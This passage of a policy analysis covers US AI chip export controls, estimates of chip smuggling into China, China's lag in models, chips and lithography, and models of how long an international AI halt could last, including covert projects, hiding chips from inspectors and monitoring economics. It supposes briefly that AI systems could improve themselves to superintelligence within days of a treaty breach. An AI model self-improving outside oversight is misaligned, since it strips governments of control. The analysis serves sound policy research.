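| November 2026 | controls on remote access, licences for five more countries | tighter |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes a long-term trend towards stricter controls. But two of the broadest rules have had little effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, four months after the Biden administration issued it. The government suspended the rule on affiliates for a year after about six weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

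The H200 licences were a large exception to the limit, since an H200 has the same score as an H100. President Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Chinese government then held up the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips reached the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

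Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It stopped shipping them in November, and its interim chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the capacity of about 750 H100s. This limit is 47 times the largest unmonitored cluster the draft AI agreement would allow. Data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.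 The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes to China.

### How many chips reached China anyway

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives an early estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the central estimate is right, smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

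*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, extends the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. By comparison, the H20s that China bought legally before April 2025 amounted to about 220,000 H100e.

The researchers made this estimate in two ways. The first begins with twelve alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, so the researchers reduced the number. They then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

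*chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that investigators found*

If half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000. The researchers repeated a more detailed version of this calculation many times with different values and got a median of 530,000. The share of smuggling that investigators found is the biggest unknown. The researchers based their central value of about 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and they considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

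For their other method, they multiplied the number of dealers selling the chips inside China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got a median of 700,000 chips. Their final estimate is an average of the two results, weighted toward the first.

The two results agree, but their ranges are so wide that some overlap was almost certain. The dealer method also borrows much of its design from the CNAS model, so the estimates are not fully independent. Two cases make up about 90 per cent of the known chips. One involves servers from the American firm Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips,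 which Epoch AI counts as up to 111,000 H100e.

The Megaspeed evidence remains in dispute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had found substantially all the missing chips in other warehouses, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in November 2026, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026).

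Public records reveal far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, which would contain about 450 chips at the price the universities paid. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in documents. The other estimates, which run to hundreds of thousands of chips, depend heavily on a few big cases and on assumptions about undetected trade.

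Later estimates are higher still. Grunewald, who helped to build the CNAS model, thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing capacity available to China. He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered the mainland under the new licences. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would power roughly a million H100s if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

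The United States has spent little on enforcement. The Center for a New American Security calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all American export controls.

### China's lag in models, chips and lithography

China's lag behind the United States and its allies is much longer in hardware than in AI models.

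Most comparisons of models use scores on standard tests. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models scored 6 per cent below the best American ones in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. A gap in scores is hard to convert into time, because scores bunch together once models can answer most of the questions. Public tests also leave out models that American companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

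Estimates in months are rougher. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) estimated the American lead to be "at least several months". Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and American measures against copying take effect.

China's lag in AI chips is clearest in quantity. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, is likely to make 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was also slightly slower than the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

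China is furthest behind in lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. A factory can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, such as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines if it exposes each layer several times. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and can print finer patterns in a single exposure. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, has never been free to sell them to China.

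In June 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) used ASML's history as a reference class and projected that China would make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. A month later, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines and would deliver the first that year.

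The forecast concerned commercial scale, so the news does not refute it. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese programme aims to make about five machines a year, while ASML makes 130. But the news does show that a forecast based on one company's history can miss an early start.

EUV is much further off. China has a prototype machine that has not made any chips. A Shanghai company showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October, but ASML's production machines need at least 250 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the light source, which is only one part of the machine, is three to five years from mass production. In Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, an analyst compares China's position with ASML's in 2004. Chipmakers began mass production with ASML's EUV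 machines 15 years later, in 2019, so at ASML's pace China would reach that point around 2041. China could get there faster because its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked.

| Technology | Latest measure | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 3–6% lower test scores | several months, perhaps up to nine |
| AI chips | Huawei makes 4% of Nvidia's computing capacity | about three years in the speed of a single chip |
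| Immersion DUV machines | first production in 2026 | about 20 years behind ASML's first machines |
| EUV machines | prototype, no chips | nearly 20 years, if commercial production begins in the late 2030s |

### Why models are only months behind

A country that lags in a technology can still buy or smuggle the products made with it. China does not need its own EUV machines while its developers can use chips that TSMC made with ASML's. By 2025, Chinese organisations working without foreign partners had developed 22 notable models whose training hardware is known, and CNAS reports that they used Chinese chips for only two. China's long lag in lithography therefore has little effect on its models until the supply of foreign chips stops.

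Chinese developers also learn from published research and from American models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, which saves much of the research and computation that went into the stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Even a large shortage of chips corresponds to a fairly short time when the whole field is moving fast. Suppose that leading developers use four times as much computation in their largest training runs each year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, that makes training twelve times more effective each year. A developer with the same algorithms but *k* times less computation is then behind by

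*lag = ln k ÷ ln 12*

years. A tenfold shortage gives a lag of about 11 months. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and American developers had only Nvidia's, the shortage would be about 25-fold on the 2026 figures and 50-fold on those for 2027. The lag would then be about 16 or 19 months. Distillation makes it shorter. A shortage of computation could also make it longer, because developers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

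### The dispute over the delay

Anthropic argues that closing off smuggled chips, rented foreign chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from stricter controls, but its estimate is close to what the formula gives if China depends on Huawei. If the present lead is about six months, stricter measures would add 6 to 18 months. Part of that gain would come from stopping distillation rather than from chip controls.

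Anthropic cites statements by executives of Chinese AI companies, who call the shortage of computing power a main constraint, as evidence that chips matter. These statements are somewhat credible because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who prefer to say that the controls are futile. But the executives have a commercial reason to ask for more chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint because smuggling is widespread, developers can improve models without more computation, and a country's success depends partly on how widely it uses AI. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower cost than its American rivals, despite having less computing power.

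DeepSeek trained that model on Nvidia chips, so its success shows only that a developer can do well with fewer American chips. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that the company used banned American chips for a later model. How widely a country uses AI matters for economic competition but has little effect on when someone first builds a dangerous system. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power and wants governments to keep them, alongside limits on the use of models and checks on cloud customers.

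Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and it did the same with the H200. Chinese firms now sell more etching and deposition equipment, which adds and shapes the layers of a chip, than the large American toolmaker KLA sells of its own products. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. Those programmes show that China already wanted its own industry, but they don't show how fast it would have built one if its companies could still have bought from Nvidia.

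China's own limits on chip imports also make it harder to measure the effect of American controls. Since mid-2025 those limits have caused some of China's chip shortage, so an analyst who attributes the whole shortage to American controls will overstate how much the controls delayed China.

The lag in models nevertheless gives a rough upper limit on the delay. If Chinese developers would at best have matched American ones under free trade, four years of controls have delayed them by no more than their current lag of several months. The delay is shorter if they would have trailed anyway, for example because they have less money to invest. It could be longer if China would otherwise have taken the lead, which Anthropic considers possible. Researchers can test these views better once the November 2026 rule has been in force for a year or two, because it covers rented chips, which earlier rules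 did not.

### An agreement that includes China

Unlike these controls, an AI halt under the draft agreement would require the Chinese government to find and register the chips itself. Selling restricted American chips is currently legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly, and Beijing has no more reason to enforce American rules than Moscow had to enforce CoCom's. If the Chinese government sincerely enforced a halt, the trade that Epoch AI measured would lose its customers. If it cheated, it could protect a covert project much better than any smuggler can, and the smuggling estimates would be of little use for judging how many chips it could hide.

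The Megaspeed case is relevant to a halt whether or not China cooperates. Nvidia had sold the chips to a customer it had officially approved as a partner, yet at first it could not locate more than a third of them. At the start of a halt, inspectors would have to trace chips from thousands of such sales. The number smuggled into China alone is currently uncertain by more than a million H100 equivalents.

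The reversals since 2025 are harder to apply to a halt on AI. The United States can tighten or loosen its own rules unilaterally, and it has done both under pressure from Nvidia, Congress and trade talks with Beijing. A treaty would be harder to change, but chip companies in both China and the United States would still have a strong reason to lobby against it.

The model lag probably understates how long a country would need to catch up during a halt. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones with the help of American chips, rented data centres and new American models to learn from. A halt would cut off the supply of better models and, if it worked, most of the unsupervised chips. A covert project would still have the models and research that existed when the halt began.

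China's slow progress in lithography is more useful evidence about a halt, because it shows what a country can make for itself. China has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors but still expects to make only a few immersion DUV machines a year. A smaller country outside the agreement would be unlikely to build its own supply of advanced chips within a decade if the existing makers of chips and lithography machines refused to sell to it.

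## Models and scenarios that put a number of years on an AI halt

Since late 2025, several writers have estimated how much time an AI halt or a milder slowdown could gain. Their figures range from six months to several decades, largely because the writers measure different things. Some count how long a rival would need to catch up, while others count how long a covert project would take or how long the agreement would last. None of them derives a figure from how long countries took to build the bomb. The only nuclear history that affects any of the figures comes from arms treaties or the Iran deal.

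### Which countries have to stop

Scher and colleagues give rough estimates alongside MIRI's draft agreement. If the United States paused alone, they think it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt enforced worldwide could last for as long as safety research needed, "potentially decades".

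The six months and the couple of years are both estimates of how long a follower would take to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. If the Chinese company went on to advance as fast as the American ones would have, the first dangerous system would arrive about six months late, or later still if the company advanced more slowly. Six months is consistent with the gap of several months between American and Chinese models in 2026.

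"Decades" is how long a halt might need to last, because the work on safety might take that long. It is not a forecast of how long a halt would last, and the number does not come from the draft's nuclear precedents.

Extending a halt from a couple of years to decades depends on what happens to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join a coalition led by the two AI superpowers, partly because they would come to understand the risks. The coalition could also offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on states that refused. Scher and colleagues think that if a state still held out, the coalition could suppress its AI development enough to remove the threat.

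The argument is strongest on supply, since a smaller state could hardly make its own advanced chips. The estimate of a couple of years therefore assumes that outsiders can keep buying chips, which the coalition could prevent. The argument is weaker on motives, because India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built the bomb even though both superpowers supported the treaty.

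Scher and colleagues also warn that waiting makes a halt harder, because chips may spread to more places and more firms may learn to make them. They think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now.

### A covert project with half a million chips

The most detailed estimate for a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published a scenario called Plan A, which *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let AI advance under joint supervision. In 2035 they pause AI development for five years at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

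The counterfactual delay in the scenario is therefore ten years, but its authors chose this as a goal. Thomas Larsen, one of them, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

The plan works only if each government can find the other's chips. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Chipmakers' sales records would help inspectors find chips outside the largest data centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of AI computing capacity. It estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

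The project also estimated how much of the world's AI computing capacity China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently. Its estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000.

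Half a million is a reasonable assumption. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already brought more chips than that into China by the end of 2025, and those chips' share of world capacity was about twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is imperfect, because much of the smuggled hardware is probably in ordinary Chinese data centres that inspectors could find. But it shows that the range depends on much better American enforcement than there has been so far.

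One reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one. An author replied that computing capacity drives progress and the project would have very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalent chips would be used for AI research, 200 times as many as the project had.

A simple calculation shows how a shortage of chips turns into years. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. The pace then follows the square root of compute, and a project with *k* times less compute than the leaders would need

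*time = √k × the time the leaders would need*

If the leaders were one year from superintelligence, the AI Futures Project's figures give these results:

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of world capacity | Leaders' research compute ÷ project's | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 22 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 | 6 |

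The second row agrees well with the scenario, in which a project begun in 2030 would succeed around 2044. The match is partly luck, because the AI Futures Project used a more detailed model. Alexander writes that a project with all of the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss would still need "somewhere north of a decade", which is more optimistic than the table's estimate.

The estimate depends as much on the square root as on the number of chips. If research depended less on compute, so that the time grew with *k*^0.3, the project with 500,000 chips would need only about five years, while with *k*^0.7 it would need about forty. The calculation also leaves out the risk of discovery and the wear on the project's chips. A commenter on the scenario thinks most of the chips would fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that could not replace them.

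Like Union Carbide's studies of centrifuge plants, this is an estimate of how much work remains and how fast a given set of resources can do it. It does not use the historical record of bomb programmes.

### The objection about leaked algorithms

Plan A requires companies to publish their research methods, but not their trained models, so that each country can see what the other is doing. This would also let a covert project read nearly every new algorithm without doing the research, so it could progress faster than its own chips would otherwise allow.

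The proposed solution is to make AI progress depend on chips. The two governments would steer companies towards larger training runs in monitored sites and away from better algorithms, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Companies would also have less reason to look for new methods if they had to share them immediately. Success is far from certain. If the plan failed and published methods kept cutting the compute requirement to a third each year, a 200-fold shortage of compute would disappear in under five years.

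A critic made a stronger objection in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that researchers who could publish freely would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on data centres would then achieve little. The critic would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who spread it. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials jointly supervised the secret research, both governments would learn of the efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge.

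Defenders of the plan think such an algorithm is unlikely. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that sudden improvements needing far less compute than the leading companies use have been rare. A participant in the other discussion thinks that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Neither gives data. A low yearly chance is also less reassuring over a long halt, since a chance of 3 per cent a year, for example, becomes 26 per cent over a decade.

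### Why the deal might break first

Alexander considers the collapse of the agreement a bigger danger than a covert project. START and New START together lasted a few decades, but the Iran deal lasted barely two years. He therefore wants the two governments to finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two. Time is also limited because dangerous AI may eventually need no more hardware than a university owns, and inspectors could then no longer find everyone able to build it.

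*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also draws on the history of arms control when it compares Plan A with Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development. It notes that the START treaties fell apart after thirty years, and says that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions.

The treaty record supports a figure of that size. The four great-power arms treaties ended at a rate of about 5.4 per cent a year. At that rate, an agreement signed in 2029 would have about a 55 per cent chance of lasting until 2040. The thirty years for START cover two treaties, which lasted only about fifteen years each.

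Plan A argues that its proposed agreement would last longer than a shutdown because both countries would keep gaining from it. Mowshowitz summarises this view as a need to keep moving forward and to give people some kind of dividend. The treaties that required little of the leading powers were long-lived, which gives the argument some support, but they did not allow the forbidden technology to advance in the meantime.

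Allowing AI to advance creates a risk if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, is about the enormous stock of chips that would build up under the plan, which a country that broke the agreement could immediately use for AI research. The plan tries to prevent this by placing China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would then destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them.

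Davidson doubts that anyone would act quickly enough. If inspectors needed several days to detect a violation, AI systems might already have improved themselves to superintelligence, or the violator might have copied the trained models elsewhere. In the scenario's default forecast, AI goes from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only two months. By 2035, an open violation could therefore succeed within weeks, even if a covert project might still need years.

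In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor at Lightcone, whose staff helped produce the scenario, suggested a version of the plan that would restrict the supply of chips instead. Research on algorithms would continue, but it would slow substantially because researchers would have few chips to test ideas on. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years "on its own" in many cases. The comment includes no calculation, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. Someone replied that the idea is one of about five plans that compete with Plan A.

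Other readers would go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them. The scenario's team replied that hidden chips would then matter more. In a world with few other chips, a covert project with 100,000 chips might improve its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040 and come within a few years of automating AI research. A supporter of dismantling thinks spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of finding such a project before then. Restricting chips slows everyone but leaves a successful cheat with fewer competitors, so the outcome depends more on detection.

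### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

Gan asks whether a long pause gives each government enough time to respond when the other cheats. In his model, a follower is six months behind a leader. It advances through its own research and through what Gan calls diffusion, which is learning from the leader's published work and copying its methods. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

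In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes the gap in capability by a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

*T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ*

months. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months, the same as MIRI's figure for an American pause. If diffusion accounts for about 80 per cent of its progress at the start, it needs twelve.

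Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project as inputs, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. The model therefore explains how a pause could gain more time than the six-month lag suggests, but it is not independent evidence that an American pause would gain a year.

Gan also tested two kinds of technology denial. Halving the rate of diffusion, which better security for algorithms might do, lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months.

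Next, he lets both countries pause. Their capabilities stay fixed, but they keep installing chips, and he assumes compute doubles every six months. A government that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more chips and needs less time to overtake its rival.

| Month of the pause when the follower starts to cheat | Months until it catches the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
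| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

This shrinking response time is the "clock" in his title. To calculate a date from it, he needs to know how much each government values the possible outcomes and what monitoring costs. For his example, he invents values for each government of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it.

Suppose inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month. They would then catch a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A government that is caught falls back to the race, worth 1.0. Compared with the race, honest cooperation is worth 1.5 more and successful cheating 2.2 more, so cheating does not pay if

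*m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w*

Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m*. Neither government will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the response time *w* is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each side more than it gains from the agreement.

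The date moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart after detecting cheating | until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | until month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | until month 25.5 |
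| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |
| Risk of catastrophe taken from the AI Futures Project | only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

The last row depends on whether the follower believes the leader's threat to restart. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, and the follower knows this. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

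Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Cheating could still succeed under what he calls cooperation, since at the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, inspectors would catch it in time in only 32 per cent of cases. He counts a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it, although in his simulation a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still reach the final level first.

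Gan's estimate of twelve months is far shorter than the AI Futures Project's decade, but the two assume different supplies of chips. Gan's follower secretly restarts a whole national programme with all its chips, while the project's covert programme has only the chips that inspectors missed. If inspectors controlled 98.5 per cent of chips, the longer estimate would apply to secret cheating. Gan's figures are a better guide when monitoring is weak or a government takes back its declared data centres.

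In Gan's equations, the response time also depends on the growth of compute, and it would stay constant if neither country added research capacity during the pause. His argument therefore counts against Plan A, which involves building many more chips, but much less against an agreement that limits their supply. Gan takes the idea of a response time from an American assessment of how to verify START, but none of his numbers come from nuclear history.

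### A breakout time for AI

An essay published in September 2026 proposes designing a halt around breakout time, as American negotiators did with Iran. Governments would cap AI capabilities low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous level. The essay considers AI dangerous if it can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack.

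The essay argues for a longer breakout time than the Iran deal's one year. AI progress speeds up as models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system could take less time than the fifth before it. Estimates of breakout time will also be poor, and the essay argues that it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months.

The author believed in September that AI was one to two years from fully automating its own improvement. To get a breakout time of two to three years, governments would therefore have to set AI capabilities back, and the essay suggests destroying the trained parameters of the strongest models, including GPT-6. But anyone can already download models that the essay puts six to eight months behind the strongest ones, and no government can recall those copies. Deletion alone would thus lengthen the breakout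 time to between one and a half and a little over two and a half years.

Limits on chips would have to provide the rest. Under Gan's assumption about research, a team with a quarter of the chips would take twice as long. The essay also proposes changing the limits in response to events. For example, if someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the governments might withdraw the strongest permitted model.

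A longer breakout time would reduce the monitoring needed, since doubling the response time in Gan's model halves the number of findings required each month. But while inspectors could calculate Iran's breakout time, nobody can yet measure how much work separates a given AI model from a dangerous one. Two governments could therefore agree on a target of three years and still disagree about which models and chips it allowed.

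| Estimate | Quantity it measures | Assumption that drives it | Role of nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 months (Scher and colleagues) | time for a Chinese company to catch up if only the US stops | China is about six months behind | none |
| a couple of years (Scher and colleagues) | time for the next developer to catch up if only the US and China stop | nobody restrains other countries | none |
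| potentially decades (Scher and colleagues) | time that safety research might need | nearly every state joins or yields to pressure | shows that states can agree to inspections |
| 10 years (AI Futures Project) | delay of superintelligence in the scenario, 2030 to 2040 | the US and China make and keep a deal | treaty lifespans as a reason not to wait longer |
| over 10 years (AI Futures Project) | time for an undetected covert project to succeed | few hidden chips and few leaked algorithms | none |
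| a decade or so (AI Futures Project) | life of an agreement to shut down AI development | rivals eventually abandon such agreements | START treaties as the main comparison |
| 15–30 years (Lightcone contributor) | time gained by restricting the supply of chips | research slows sharply without chips | none |
| 12 months (Gan) | time for a follower to catch a halted leader | the follower learns mostly from the leader | none |
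| 18.9 months, or 31.8 with cheaper monitoring (Gan) | how far into a pause cooperation remains worthwhile | invented payoffs and costs, compute doubling every six months | source of the idea of a response time |
| 2–3 years (September 2026 essay) | target for the time from permitted to dangerous AI | governments can measure the distance to danger | the Iran deal's one-year target as the model |

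## Adjusting nuclear delays to AI: the differences and a worked estimate

Successful bomb programmes that began in 1970 or later took about 17 years on average. That figure does not carry over directly to AI, because AI developers need different inputs, far more people already own them, and a success is much easier to copy.

### Differences that lengthen the delay

Pakistan and Iran could choose among many suppliers of centrifuge parts, whereas single firms dominate several steps in the production of advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, because few factories exist. This would stay feasible even if dangerous training runs became much smaller, since a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than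 a secret data centre. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) also considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. A covert project would therefore have to rely mainly on the chips it held when the halt began.

Those chips would gradually wear out, whereas highly enriched uranium keeps indefinitely. SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study of its Llama model found a chip failure rate of 9 per cent a year. At that rate, half of a stock of chips would fail in a little over seven years. Some analysts put the useful life of an AI chip at two or three years, while Nvidia defends a figure of four to six.

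The short estimates of chip lifespan partly reflect when chips stop being profitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip becomes uneconomic once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. A government determined to build a dangerous system could ignore that limit. Goedecke has collected signs that chips last longer. Google says that some of its AI chips have run for eight years, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Chips wearing out would therefore help a halt, but only slowly.

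### Differences that shorten the delay

No rival had enough fissile material for a bomb when the United States began to guard it, whereas an AI halt would begin after companies had sold about 20 million advanced chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so most of the stock would be easy to find. In a post on covert projects, a member of MIRI's team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape inspectors.

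Small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though nobody had tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if it were deliberately concealed.

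Trained models are also easy to copy. The largest openly available ones take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove a developer has deleted them all. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would therefore have to watch for computing systems far smaller than those used to train it. Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

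Commercial demand adds to the stock of AI chips every year. Hatz collects objections from critics of the nuclear analogy, who stress that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies develop it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. At that pace, if the same share escaped inspectors, each year of waiting before a halt would triple the hidden computing capacity.

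Demand could also help keep chips off the black market. A reader of MIRI's post worried that drug cartels would buy up chips that a halt had made useless. MIRI replied that owners could still earn money by running existing models on monitored chips, so the chips would keep a legal market.

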